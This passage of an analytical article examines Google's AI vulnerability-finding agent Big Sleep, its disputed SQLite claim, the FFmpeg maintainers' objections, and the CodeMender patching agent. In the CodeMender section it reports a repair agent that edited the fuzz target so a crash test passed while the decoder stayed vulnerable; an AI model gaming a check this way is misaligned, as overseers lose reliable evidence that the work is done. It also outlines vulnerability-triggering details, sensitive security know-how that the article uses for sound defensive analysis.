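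If there was an attack to foil, the intelligence analysts deserve most of the credit. Without their clues, Big Sleep would at best have produced another SQLite bug report, and nobody would have known that it was urgent. Big Sleep probably saved time, which could be very valuable when attackers are nearly ready, but how valuable depends on how long Stolyarov and his colleagues would have needed on their own. "Could not immediately identify" could mean a delay of a day or of several months. Joyce writes that speed and accuracy "made all the difference", but she gives no figures for either.

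### What outsiders can confirm

SQLite's developers confirm that released versions contained the flaw and that they fixed it. Anyone can also run Google's scripts on the versions before and after the fix. None of this shows that attackers knew about the flaw, and neither SQLite's page nor the CVE entry mentions them.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, adds its own assessment to many CVE entries, including whether the flaw has been exploited. The change history of the CVE Program's entry shows that this value was "none" on 15 July 2025, the day of Google's announcement. By April 2026, CISA had changed it to "poc" (proof of concept), which means that test code is public, but not to "active", the value for real attacks. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* also pointed out that CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities contained no SQLite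 flaws and that there seemed to be no reports of real attacks using one, though it acknowledged that the catalogue is incomplete.

If Google stopped the attack in time, nobody would have seen the exploit in use and CISA would have had nothing to record, so the absence of a record is not evidence against Google. But the public evidence would look the same if the attackers had only been experimenting, or if Google's analysts had misread the clues. The lack of earlier attacks through SQLite makes the story somewhat more surprising, which is a reason to want more evidence than usual.

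CIRCL shows that the flaw had an EPSS score of 0.725 in September 2026. EPSS estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days, and this score was higher than that of about 99% of vulnerabilities. But the forecast was made more than a year after June 2025, when Google had already publicised the flaw and released test scripts, so it is almost no evidence of what attackers had in June 2025.

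### Whether the flaw was critical

Walker and Joyce both called the flaw critical, but Google's formal ratings are lower. Google scored it 7.2 on the CVSS scale, where "critical" begins at 9.0, and its August advisory also rated the severity as high. In the CVE entry, Google set the optional supplier urgency rating to "green", the second-lowest of four levels. This rating seems odd given an imminent attack, although a fix had been available for more than two weeks by then.

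Among the other published scores, only the 9.8 listed by INCIBE is in the critical range. The US database now gives 7.7. Red Hat also scored the flaw 7.7, called it "Important rather than Critical" and knew of no evidence that it let anyone run code or gain extra privileges.

Walker may have used "critical" in its everyday sense. By design, a CVSS base score doesn't account for whether an attack is imminent, and a flaw rated 7.2 that a capable group is ready to exploit can be more urgent than a 9.8 that nobody has tried to exploit. If so, his use of the word rests on the same undisclosed intelligence as the rest of the claim. Readers of a security announcement will usually take "critical" as a severity rating, and SecurityWeek repeated the word in its headline.

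SQLite's developers would object to the word "vulnerability" as well as "critical". They write that almost all the bugs in CVE entries about SQLite are "just bugs and not true vulnerabilities". Their main argument is that an attacker who can run any query can do damage without a bug, since a valid query can use up all of a machine's processor time or memory. In their view, the real vulnerability is usually the SQL injection in the application. By August 2026, their list of CVEs included six numbers for reported flaws that they called unreproducible and apparently AI hallucinations.

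The argument is convincing for bugs that merely crash SQLite but weaker for memory corruption, which could let an attacker break out of the database and take over the application around it. Google says CVE-2025-6965 is a memory corruption flaw. SQLite's developers mention only a read in their entry for it, though they mention writes in entries for other flaws. They may disagree with Google's analysis, or may never have updated the entry after the August advisory. They haven't rejected the analysis outright, though they did reject a 2021 entry's claim of remote code execution, which they call "misinformation".

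### What Google has disclosed since, and what would settle the matter

Google declined to tell The Record who the attackers were or what indicators its analysts had found, and it refused SecurityWeek's request for more technical details. Keeping this information private is reasonable because attackers who learn which traces revealed them will stop leaving those traces, and the details may expose a victim or a partner who shared information in confidence. Withholding the technical details in July also gave users more time to install the fix.

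The technical details became public on 25 August. In September, Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, shared the advisory with a public security mailing list (*SQLite*, 2025). The advisory explains the flaw well, but it doesn't mention attackers or Big Sleep, and its scripts are Google's own reproductions of the flaw.

Google has been more open about other attacks. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., March 2026) reviews 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. For a flaw in Samsung phones, it explains that a lead from Meta brought suspicious image files to Google's attention, reports when people had uploaded the files to a public malware database, and describes how the attack worked. For flaws in Oracle's business software, it dates the first exploitation and describes the extortion campaign that followed. The review leaves out the SQLite case, mostly because it counts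 only flaws that attackers exploited before a patch existed. Still, it shows that Google can publish useful evidence about an attack without revealing everything it knows.

Google used more cautious language about a similar case in 2026. Its analysts had found a criminal's zero-day exploit, apparently developed with AI, before a planned large-scale attack. Google wrote in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack. That wording would have suited the SQLite case too, because it is very hard to know what attackers would have done.

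The best evidence that attackers had the flaw would be part of their exploit, with proof that it existed before 27 June 2025. Google could have established the date without revealing the file at the time by publishing a cryptographic hash of it in July 2025 (a short fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the original). It could then have released the file years later for others to compare. Confirmation from another organisation that had seen the intelligence, such as CISA or the maker of the targeted software, would also help. To show that an attack was imminent, Google would need to describe the preparations, such as a server ready to deliver the exploit to chosen victims.

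Big Sleep's share of the work is easier to document. Google could publish the clues its staff gave the agent, how many runs the agent made and how long it took, much as Google published excerpts from the successful run in 2024. Outsiders can also test part of the claim, because the old code is still public. They could give an agent a version of SQLite from before the fix, first with no hint and then with the hint that attackers have an unknown flaw in it, and compare how often the agent finds this flaw. The model must have been trained before late June 2025, since a newer model's training data may include descriptions of the flaw.

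## Big Sleep's later reports and the FFmpeg maintainers' objections

The two SQLite flaws show that Big Sleep can find real bugs, but two publicised bugs in nine months would hardly change the balance between attackers and defenders. In July 2025, Walker wrote that Google was also deploying the agent on widely used open source projects, and it soon reported many more flaws. These later reports are better evidence that the agent finds bugs regularly, but they also made work for volunteer developers, some of whom objected publicly.

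### Twenty flaws in open source software

In August 2025, Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security, announced that the company had reported "the first 20 vulnerabilities" discovered with Big Sleep. Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* reports that most were in open source software. The affected projects included the image editor ImageMagick and FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play and convert audio and video. It is unclear whether the SQLite flaws were among the 20. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reports that the 20 vulnerabilities came from a large-scale run of the agent, but Google does not seem to have disclosed how large.

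A Google spokesperson said the company had "a human expert in the loop before reporting", although the agent had found and reproduced each flaw by itself, according to *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities*, an Ammon News reprint of a TechCrunch article. The expert review protects maintainers from false reports, but it also makes the agent harder to judge, because nobody outside Google knows how many of its findings the experts rejected.

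Google withheld the details until the maintainers had time to write fixes, so at first outsiders couldn't assess how severe the flaws were. FFmpeg's own records confirm at least one Big Sleep find from that summer. The Linux distributor openSUSE keeps a copy of the fix, which FFmpeg developer Michael Niedermayer wrote on 28 July and marked "Found-by: Google Big Sleep". He added that "a prettier solution is welcome", which suggests he was in a hurry. The flaw, later numbered CVE-2025-59728, was that FFmpeg added a slash to the end of a web address without reserving space for it, and so wrote one byte past the end of an array. Niedermayer had no reason to flatter Google, so his note is good evidence that Big Sleep found the flaw, but a single misplaced byte is usually of little use to an attacker.

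The disclosed flaws appear on Big Sleep's public issue tracker after a delay. Under the terms that Google Project Zero (2019) sends with each of its own reports, the details become public 30 days after users can get a fix, or after 90 days if there is no fix by then. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reports that all the agent's finds in open source software will eventually reach the tracker. The tracker is therefore a reasonable record of what Google reported, but it does not include the agent's mistakes.

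### Credits from Chrome and Apple

Google also credited Big Sleep, alongside outside researchers, in a Chrome update from August 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Google patches critical Chrome bugs enabling code execution*. Another update fixed a more serious bug that Big Sleep had found in ANGLE, which translates a web page's graphics commands for the computer's hardware. The bug was a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up, and a malicious web page could trigger it. Hackread's *Google Big Sleep AI Tool Finds Critical Chrome Vulnerability* gives the bug a CVSS score of 9.8 and reports no sign that attackers had used it.

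That score is well above the 7.2 Google gave the 2025 SQLite flaw. The higher score seems fair, since an attacker only has to get someone to open a web page. But here too, Google was confirming a finding in its own product.

Apple, a competitor of Google, provides more independent confirmation. In its notes for the November 2025 release of Safari, Apple credited Big Sleep with finding flaws in WebKit, the browser's engine, BTW Media reported. The flaws could cause crashes and memory corruption, but Apple doesn't publish severity scores in these notes. WebKit is open source, so these finds don't show whether the agent could cope with software whose code it cannot read, which Childs doubted.

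Chrome's release notes have since become much less useful for tracking Big Sleep. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), from July, covers 370 security fixes and credits the company's internal finds to "Google". One of these is a critical use-after-free in the code that assembles the layers of a web page. Big Sleep, the Chrome team's newer AI system, a fuzzer or an employee might have found it.

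### The latest count

Google's most recent detailed count covers V8, the part of Chrome that runs the JavaScript in web pages. Since April 2026, Big Sleep has automatically reviewed new V8 code every day, writing a test case for each bug it finds. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared the first six months of these reports with those of Fuzzilli, a fuzzer made for JavaScript engines.

| April to September 2026 | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
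|---|---|---|
| All reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix | 45 | 37 |

The last row is the most meaningful because it excludes duplicates and behaviour that V8's developers intended, and counts only reports that at least one code change refers to. Big Sleep's latest countable total is therefore 45 vulnerabilities in one program over six months. This is a different count from the 55 V8 issues that Google reports from a test of one of its models.

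Most of the other reports were not false alarms. Big Sleep initially found many configuration problems, such as a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings that did not work properly yet. Groß considers these legitimate but of little real-world security importance. Fuzzilli's total shrinks because it includes duplicates. The same bug can crash V8 in slightly different places, and Google's software files a new report each time. About 47% of Big Sleep's vulnerability reports led to a fix, compared with 21% of Fuzzilli's, so developers probably wasted less time on Big Sleep's.

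In 2024, the Big Sleep team guessed that a fuzzer built for its target would do at least as well as the agent. V8 is a good test of this because Fuzzilli is such a fuzzer and has been improving for years. Groß calls the result roughly a tie, with a small advantage for Big Sleep, which is impressive for a general-purpose agent. He warns that the result may not hold for other programs.

The two tools also found different bugs. Only 25% of the reported vulnerabilities were found by both, but comparing reports tends to underestimate the overlap, probably in part because the slower tool can no longer find a bug once developers have fixed it. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, Groß estimated the overlap at about 60%, which still leaves about 40% that only one tool could find. Groß recommends using both. According to Google, the Chrome team agrees that fuzzing is still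 especially good at finding bugs that arise when distant parts of the code interact.

Both tools send their results to ClusterFuzz, a Google system that sorts crashes and files reports automatically. Apparently, nobody reviews a V8 report before a developer receives it, whereas an expert checked every report in the August 2025 batch. Google can skip this review for V8 because it employs many of the people who handle the reports. Groß gives the exact searches behind his figures so that others can repeat the count, although Google may keep the details of a recent bug private until most users have the fix.

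### A related flaw that Big Sleep had not reported

*Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes AFuzz, a system built by two researchers at the South Korean university KAIST. AFuzz starts from known V8 bugs, much as Big Sleep did with SQLite. One agent works out what caused the old bug, and a second looks for places where the same mistake could occur. A third writes code to trigger the suspected new bug, and a fourth reruns that code and checks the result. All four agents used Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic.

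One of their starting points was CVE-2025-10892, a V8 flaw that they credit to Big Sleep based on its issue tracker. It closely resembles the 2025 SQLite flaw. Maglev, one of V8's compilers, records the number of inputs to each operation in a 16-bit field, which can hold at most 65,535. JavaScript functions called generators can pause partway through. When one pauses, V8 saves all its local variables, and Maglev counts each as an input, along with at least two others. A generator with 65,534 local variables therefore has at least 65,536 inputs. The field can't hold that number, so the count starts again from zero. V8's developers had written a check for this error but, as in SQLite, it runs only in debug builds.

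AFuzz found the same mistake in Turboshaft, another V8 compiler. The code that triggers it looks completely different, as it is written in WebAssembly, a low-level language that browsers also run, and contains two lists of 33,000 jumps that all lead to the same place. This gives an operation 66,000 inputs, but V8 records only 464. Later stages of the compiler rely on the wrong number, which could let an attacker corrupt memory and perhaps run their own code. The researchers received an $11,000 bounty for the flaw, now listed as CVE-2026-2649. The same Big Sleep report also led AFuzz to a second overflow, which earned a $5,000 bounty.

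Outsiders using AFuzz were the first to find a close relative of a bug Big Sleep had found. This is a slight mark against Big Sleep, which grew out of a project to automate variant analysis, but it is weak evidence that AFuzz is the better tool. Nobody outside Google knows whether Big Sleep ever searched Turboshaft for this mistake, or for how long. AFuzz also used a model from 2026, while Big Sleep found its bug in 2025. V8's developers evidently missed the related flaw too when they fixed the first one.

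Park and Yun also note that Google does not disclose Big Sleep's architecture. Google described Naptime's tools and published parts of the 2024 SQLite run, but outsiders can't tell how the agent has changed since. These details may matter less than one would expect, because in one of the researchers' tests, a single agent that divided up its own work did about as well as their four-stage system. If that is generally true, much of the ability comes from the underlying model, and a competent attacker could build something similar.

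Publishing bug reports also carries a risk, because an attacker could do what AFuzz did and use a report of a fixed bug to find an unfixed one. Google can best reduce this risk by searching for related bugs before it publishes each report, which is the kind of work Big Sleep was designed to do.

### Missing runs, false alarms and costs

Park and Yun are more open about their failures than Google. In about a month, AFuzz worked through some 750 of the 3,146 old bugs they had collected, as many as they could afford. It found 40 bugs, three of which were duplicates. V8's developers had fixed 28 by the time of the paper, and four earned bounties. The researchers report spending $1,068 to analyse 669 of the old bugs, not including the search for new ones. They ran Fuzzilli for 72 hours as a comparison, and it found nothing. Google's continuous use of Fuzzilli led to 37 fixed vulnerabilities in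 six months, so this short run, like Google's AFL test on SQLite, is weak evidence of what a fuzzer can do.

Google has published nothing as complete for Big Sleep. Without the number of runs, outsiders can't tell whether the agent is improving. The 45 V8 vulnerabilities of 2026 could reflect a better model than the one behind the August 2025 batch, or just more computing. When the agent reports nothing about a project, outsiders also can't tell whether the project is in good shape or Google hasn't searched it.

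Other groups have published such figures. De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, searched more than 4,000 open source projects with a small model on three desktop machines and confirmed 187 memory-safety findings, so most projects had none. The search took little compute, but stronger AI agents and people then had to verify the results, and the paper's efficiency claims exclude that work.

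The share of findings that Google's experts rejected before reporting the 20 flaws would show how much the agent depends on people. If they rejected 49 in 50 rather than one in ten, they were doing much of the work, not just quality control. A rejection rate that high is plausible because De Wachter and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a leading model, used without special tools, found an unknown flaw in an operating system's kernel but produced roughly 50 false leads for each real one. Big Sleep probably produces far fewer because it tests its own findings, but only Google knows how many.

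Cost per bug matters most for the claim that AI favours defenders. De Wachter and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $1.2 million on a single run that found and patched 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, or roughly $1,280 each. AFuzz's four paid vulnerabilities earned an average of $8,750, which gives a rough idea of what a V8 vulnerability is worth to Google. If Big Sleep could find one for $1,000, it would be a bargain for Google, and a small software company could afford a similar search, but so could a criminal group. Groß gives no cost per bug for Big Sleep or ClusterFuzz. He explains that Google has put some effort into making ClusterFuzz more efficient but has not done the same for Big Sleep.

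### The quarrel with FFmpeg

FFmpeg's developers were struggling with security reports before the argument became public. On 6 August 2025, in *fuzzer and security issues*, Niedermayer (2025) asked colleagues on the project's mailing list for help with a surge of new issues. Two days later, he wrote that OSS-Fuzz had 17 open security vulnerabilities in FFmpeg and 57 open issues of all kinds, and that "fully AI" reports from Big Sleep were now arriving as well. He said this continuous stream was one reason version 8.0 was late. Most of the backlog came from ordinary fuzzing, so Big Sleep was adding to an existing problem. But OSS-Fuzz is also a Google service, so the volunteers may not have cared much which of the two had produced a report.

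The bug that became famous was in FFmpeg's decoder for LucasArts Smush, a video format from 1990s computer games. The project said it affected the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a 1995 game. FFmpeg's developers fixed the bug and then called the finding "CVE slop", according to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*. TechSpot reported that the project had written earlier in October that it took security extremely seriously, but that "fixes are written by volunteers".

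FFmpeg's developers accepted that the bug was real, but questioned whether trillion-dollar companies should use AI to find flaws in volunteers' code without also providing the fixes. A company can produce bug reports for as long as it pays for computing, but someone who understands the decoder has to read each report, then write and test a fix. When volunteers spend an evening on a format that almost nobody uses, they have less time for more widely used formats and for finishing releases that contain other security fixes.

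The deadline makes this worse because Google publishes the details after 90 days even if the volunteers have not fixed the bug, which makes it easier for attackers to harm FFmpeg's users. Google is one of those users. A commenter on Slashdot (2025) pointed out that Chrome, YouTube and Android all seem to use FFmpeg, so Google could announce a vulnerability in its own software that it had not tried to fix.

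The best argument on Google's side is that the game's age is irrelevant, because an attacker can exploit the Smush decoder even if the victim doesn't play *Rebel Assault II*. The attacker can send a malicious file in the old format to a program or website that accepts videos. If that program lets FFmpeg choose the decoder, FFmpeg may pick the vulnerable one. FFmpeg is meant to play every video file ever made, so attackers can choose from many old decoders that few people maintain. After a report, the makers of other products can switch off a decoder they don't need, even before a fix exists.

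Staying silent would also be worse for FFmpeg than reporting a flaw without a patch, because someone else could still find the flaw. Project Zero adopted fixed deadlines because a company that receives a private report with no publication date can leave its users exposed indefinitely. In online discussions, people who sided with Google added that its engineers had contributed plenty of code to FFmpeg over the years.

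Google has the better argument on whether to report the bug, but the volunteers are right that Google should do more of the repair work. By the time Big Sleep has written a file that triggers a bug, it has usually worked out much of what is wrong, so drafting a fix would take Google relatively little work and could save a volunteer hours. CodeMender, which Google presented in the same month as the Smush dispute, partly addresses this, although maintainers still have to review the patches it writes.

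### Announcing that a flaw exists

Google had meanwhile put more public pressure on maintainers with a new trial policy. On 29 July 2025, Willis (2025), of Project Zero, announced that the team would publish the name of the project or company, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Big Sleep also took part in the trial.

Willis wanted to shorten what he calls the upstream patch gap, the time between when a project has a fix and when products that contain its code adopt it. Fedora's slow adoption of the 2025 SQLite fix is an example. If the makers of these products know early that a fix is coming, they can prepare for it and ask about its progress.

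He also answered the objection that the notices would help attackers. Google would publish no technical details before the deadline, he said, so a notice was "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". He conceded that the policy might bring unwelcome attention to suppliers whose code nobody else builds into products, but said they accounted for a minority of Project Zero's reports. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that he had mixed feelings about the change.

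This reasoning only partly fits FFmpeg. Many products contain its code, so early notice could be very useful to their makers. But Willis seems to have had mainly companies in mind, and mentions the makers of chipsets and their drivers. A company can respond to public pressure by assigning more staff to a problem, whereas volunteers may just feel harassed.

Willis may also have underestimated how much a short notice can help an attacker who has an AI agent. Google says Big Sleep found the 2025 SQLite flaw from "limited indicators". A notice that names only FFmpeg gives an attacker much less information than Google's analysts had, because FFmpeg is huge. But some notices are narrower, such as those that name Apple's image codecs. An attacker who knew that a serious flaw existed there would have a good reason to keep searching.

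Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page tracks the trial for the team's own reports, which are separate from Big Sleep's. By 3 November 2026, suppliers had dealt with 57 of the flaws reported that year, in a median time of 42 days. The open source font library FreeType resolved four reports within four days each. Six flaws were past their deadline without a fix, and five of those were in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Google applies the rule to itself, but even with its resources it doesn't always fix a flaw within 90 days.

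The trial was supposed to make it easier to see when fixes reach people's devices, but for 46 of the 57 resolved flaws, the page lists the date of the first protected device as "Unknown". The policy has therefore produced good data on how quickly suppliers write fixes, but little on the delay that Willis most wanted to reduce.

### What changed afterwards

By July 2026, Google had joined other donors in giving $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers respond quickly to vulnerability reports. It was also a founding member of Akrites, which is setting up a central clearinghouse for such reports and a team to handle security incidents. Google does not say how much of the $12.5 million it contributed, and it is unclear whether FFmpeg has received any of the money. A clearinghouse could help more than a grant if it removes duplicates and weak reports before volunteers see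 them.

Google has also had to protect its own developers from too many bug reports. After a surge in early 2026, the Chrome team changed its reward programme to favour reports that add to what Google finds internally and that its automated systems can easily process. The team estimates that automated sorting saves hundreds of hours of developer time a month. FFmpeg's volunteers, who were far fewer and had no such system, were asking for similar consideration in 2025.

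There is no sign yet that the growing number of reports has slowed repairs in general. The survey *SoK* (2026), published in November, found that CVE records more than doubled in 2026 while the time from report to fix did not change noticeably. That is reassuring, but a few volunteer projects could easily be struggling without noticeably changing an industry-wide figure.

The FFmpeg maintainers' workload no longer depends much on Google. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, reported 21 security issues in FFmpeg in late July 2026. In August it reported seven more flaws, all with CVE numbers and six of them rated high or critical. Google and Anthropic had both scanned the same code earlier that year.

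## CodeMender and its first 72 patches

FFmpeg's volunteers wanted Google to send fixes along with its bug reports. But a wrong fix still takes a maintainer time to read and test, and it can add a new flaw if nobody notices the mistake. CodeMender is Google's attempt to automate the repair and most of the checking. Popa and Flynn presented it after six months of development, when 72 of its fixes were already in open source projects. On the same day, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, described CodeMender as part of an effort to give defenders a "decisive advantage".

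### From a crash report to a patch

A repair begins with evidence of a flaw, typically a crash report. Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has passed its reports to CodeMender automatically (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). A crash report shows which line the program was running when it failed and what kind of error occurred. The mistake that caused the error is often elsewhere in the code, so CodeMender looks for the root cause. It runs on Gemini Deep Think models, which reason at length before they answer, and has a debugger and a source code browser, much as Naptime did.

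*CodeMechanic* (Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why an agent needs both tools. An HTML parser crashed on a line that only checks whether CUR is zero. CUR is a macro, an abbreviation that the compiler replaces with longer code, and here it stands for the character at the parser's current position in its input. To understand the crash, an agent has to know where that input begins and ends, but even a hundred lines of code around the crash don't show this. Having the tools is not enough either. The model in this example kept listing the local variables, although the result was the same each time, and never looked up the macro.

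Once CodeMender has a theory of the cause, it writes a candidate patch. A bad patch can easily pass the obvious test, which is to run the crashing input again. Zheng and colleagues, three of whom work at Google, describe how another repair agent dealt with a heap overflow in a video decoder. (The heap is the memory a program requests while it runs.) The agent changed how the fuzz target allocated memory instead of fixing the decoder. This stopped the crash but left the decoder as vulnerable as before.

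CodeMender therefore has several other ways to examine a patch. Popa and Flynn list five, which also help it find root causes:

| Technique | What it does |
|---|---|
| Static analysis | Examines code without running it, for example to trace where a value can end up |
| Dynamic analysis | Observes the program as it runs, for example to catch accesses to the wrong memory |
| Differential testing | Runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results |
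| Fuzzing | Tries large numbers of varied inputs to provoke new crashes |
| SMT solving | Works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once |

Fuzzing and differential testing check only the inputs they run, but an SMT solver can sometimes rule out an error for every possible input. For example, SQLite's 2025 fix rejects column positions above a limit. One could use a solver to search for a position that passes the new check but is too large for the 16-bit field. It would find none, because the limit is never higher than 32,767. This would rule out only that error, and only if the logical conditions given to the solver match the real code. Google has not explained how often CodeMender uses each technique, or whether every patch goes through all five.

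A second language model then checks the new code against the old for unintended changes in behaviour. Kotsovinos and Flynn describe several such "critique" agents, which also check security and coding style. If a check fails, CodeMender revises the patch. In one of Google's examples, the reviewing model flagged an edited function as no longer doing the same job as the original, and CodeMender corrected it.

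Review by a language model is useful because most projects' own tests cover only part of their code. But it is weaker evidence than a crash or a compiler error, because the reviewing model can accept the same plausible but wrong argument that misled the model writing the patch. Google has not published how often its reviewing models make mistakes. In 2025, people reviewed every patch as the final step.

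### The two published repairs

Google illustrated the repair process with two patches but did not name the projects. In the first, the crash report showed a heap buffer overflow. CodeMender studied the debugger's output, searched the code and concluded that the real problem was how the program tracked XML elements.

XML is a text format in which elements can contain other elements, so a parser usually keeps a stack of the elements it is currently inside. It adds an element at the opening tag and removes it at the closing tag. If it does either at the wrong moment, the stack no longer matches the document, and code that relies on the stack can later write to the wrong place and cause an overflow. A length check at the line that crashed might have stopped this crash without correcting the stack error, which could then cause trouble elsewhere. CodeMender's final patch changed only a few lines.

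A length check at the crash site is still useful as a temporary measure, and Zheng and colleagues built a system, CodeMechanic, to add such checks. It works out which memory the program is allowed to use and makes the program exit just before it accesses memory outside that range. An attacker can still crash the program but can't use that access to take control, and the developers have time to write a proper repair. Because CodeMechanic can add only this kind of check, it has few ways to break anything else. CodeMender attempts the proper repair, which is more useful to a maintainer but can go wrong in many more ways.

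The second published patch dealt with an error in an object's lifetime, the time from when a program sets aside memory for the object until it releases that memory. The use-after-free that Big Sleep found in Chrome is also a lifetime error. Such errors are hard to fix because one part of a program may release the memory while another part, perhaps in a different file, still has to use it.

This project also generates some of its C code with its own generator. Rerunning the generator usually overwrites any correction made to a generated file, so the repair has to go into the generator, where CodeMender made it. This is more impressive than the XML repair because no other project uses that generator, so the model could not have learned much about it from other code. It is also riskier, because a change to a generator can affect every file it produces.

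Both examples suggest that the agent can reason well about unfamiliar code. But Google chose them and didn't name the projects, so readers can't check the full patches or how the maintainers responded.

### Bounds checks for libwebp

CodeMender's best-documented work adds safety checks to the image library libwebp rather than repairing a known flaw. Attackers used a 2023 vulnerability in libwebp, CVE-2023-4863, against iPhones.

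In C, a pointer is just a memory address. Nothing attached to it shows how much memory the program may use from there, so the compiler can't tell whether an access is out of bounds. An extension called -fbounds-safety lets programmers supply the missing information as annotations. The compiler then adds checks, and the program stops if an access fails one. The main annotations, without the prefix that libwebp adds to their names, are:

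| Annotation | What it tells the compiler | Check |
|---|---|---|
| single | The pointer refers to one item | The compiler rejects code that uses it as an array |
| counted_by(n) | The pointer refers to n items | Accesses must stay within n |
| bidi_indexable | The pointer carries its own lower and upper limits | Accesses must stay within them |
| unsafe_indexable | The limits are unknown | None |
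| unsafe_forge_bidi_indexable | The programmer vouches for the limits | Accesses must stay within the stated limits, even if these are wrong |

People prepared libwebp for this work. In July 2025, a contributor who signs as mxms added an option to build part of the library with the extension. In August, mxms marked every pointer in that part as unsafe (*Apply "default unsafe" annotation across webputils*) so that the library would still build while the annotation was incomplete. Each later annotation could then replace an unchecked pointer with a checked one.

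One of Popa and Flynn's examples shows the agent responding to a compiler error about a pointer named bit_depths. libwebp's *Commit Graph* (2025), a public log of changes, lists a change titled "Add fbounds-safety annotations for bit_depths" on 14 August. Over the following week, it lists 15 more changes of the same kind by Arman Hasanzadeh, whom the CodeMender announcement credits. None of them mentions CodeMender, so the connection is an inference, though a strong one.

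The log entries are more informative than the announcement because each has a "Reasoning" section that explains the annotation. One entry concerns a structure that libwebp uses to write compressed data, which contains pointers to the start of a block of memory, its end, and the current position. The first attempt declared the end as the limit for the other two pointers, which the compiler doesn't allow. The second used pointers that carry their own limits, but these have a different layout in memory, so parts of the library built with other settings could no longer use the structure. The final version checks the start pointer but not the current position. This fits Google's description of an agent that corrects its own errors, but also shows that annotated code can still contain unchecked pointers.

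Another entry gives the size of an image's data as its height times its width. The function moves from row to row by a distance called the stride, which is larger than the width if there is unused space between rows. According to the entry, the function's only caller always sets the stride equal to the width, so the annotation is correct for now. If someone later calls the function with a larger stride, the check could stop the program even though nothing is wrong. A reviewer can judge this risk from the explanation in the entry.

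Annotation suits an AI agent. It is tedious for people, a failed attempt usually produces a compiler error, and a finished annotation can block flaws nobody has found. It also gives attackers less help than an ordinary security fix, because it reveals only an array's length.

### Whether the annotations would have stopped the 2023 attack

Popa and Flynn claim that the annotations would have made CVE-2023-4863 "unexploitable forever", along with most other buffer overflows in the annotated parts of libwebp. The flaw was in BuildHuffmanTable, a function that uses numbers in an image file to build the tables libwebp needs to decompress the image. An attacker could choose numbers that made the tables need more memory than libwebp had set aside, so the function wrote past the end of it. A correct bounds check would have stopped the program at the first write outside that memory. The victim's app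 would have crashed, which is much better than letting an attacker take control of it.

The claim depends on the limits being right, and the compiler cannot fully verify them in this function. libwebp's *Add fbounds-safety annotations in huffman_utils.c/.h* explains that BuildHuffmanTable now receives a pointer that carries its own limits. The calling code has to supply those limits without the compiler verifying them, because the original pointer is unchecked. The same happens in a smaller function that BuildHuffmanTable uses to fill the table, because the compiler cannot verify the spacing of the entries.

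The check would have caught the 2023 overflow if the stated size had matched the memory libwebp set aside, but a size based on the same faulty assumption that caused the flaw would have made the compiler enforce the wrong limit. Google could test this by adding equivalent annotations to the vulnerable version and opening a malicious image, but Popa and Flynn do not report such a test. Their claim is plausible, but "forever" is too strong because the check relies on sizes the compiler can't verify.

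Users must also have a copy of libwebp that includes the checks. *Add WEBP_ENABLE_FBOUNDS_SAFETY to CMakeLists.txt* (mxms, 2025) describes the extension as an option for people with "a supported toolchain", meaning a suitable compiler and related software. Its example uses a compiler built from the Swift programming language's version of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler software. Anyone who builds libwebp without the option gets a working library with no added checks. *Create src/utils/bounds_safety.h*, by the same contributor, keeps the annotations from breaking other compilers and lists "Off everywhere" as one of the set-ups libwebp has to support.

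Many browsers, apps and operating systems contain their own copy of libwebp, so each maker has to turn the checks on and ship a new version. Apple is probably in the best position to do this, on the iPhone, because it developed -fbounds-safety and controls how its software is built. A small app maker who uses a standard compiler may get no benefit from the annotations.

Bounds checks could discourage some software makers because each check takes a little time. In October 2023, shortly after the iPhone attack, someone suggested adding more of them to BuildHuffmanTable. A reply in libwebp's *Issue 622 in webp* (2023) noted that this code is critical to performance. Low-level functions often rely on known assumptions, or on checks elsewhere, to run "as fast as possible". Compilers can remove some checks that are provably unnecessary, but the CodeMender announcement doesn't include figures for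 how much the rest slow libwebp down.

The annotation was also unfinished when Google announced it. The libwebp log shows that the part containing BuildHuffmanTable was annotated by 27 August. Developers were still preparing the main decoder on 25 October, almost three weeks after the announcement, and *Fix -fbounds-safety errors in dec* (Hasanzadeh, 2025) added annotations there on 1 December. Even a fully annotated library could still have lifetime errors, like the one in Google's second published repair, because the extension checks where a program reads or writes but not whether the memory is still in use.

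### What the 72 fixes were

Popa and Flynn write that they "upstreamed" 72 security fixes, meaning that projects accepted them into their official code. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind unveils CodeMender, an AI agent that autonomously patches software vulnerabilities* (2025) reported that CodeMender had "submitted" 72. The difference matters because, without a count of submissions or rejections, 72 accepted fixes could come from 80 submissions or from several hundred. The announcement adds only that projects had accepted "many" of the patches.

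Google had disclosed more about an earlier project. In January 2024, it reported that an AI system for writing patches had resolved 15% of the bugs it was given (Google, 2024). That rate was modest, but it showed readers how often the system failed. The count of 72 fixes doesn't show whether CodeMender does better, although it very likely does, given how much models improved in the meantime.

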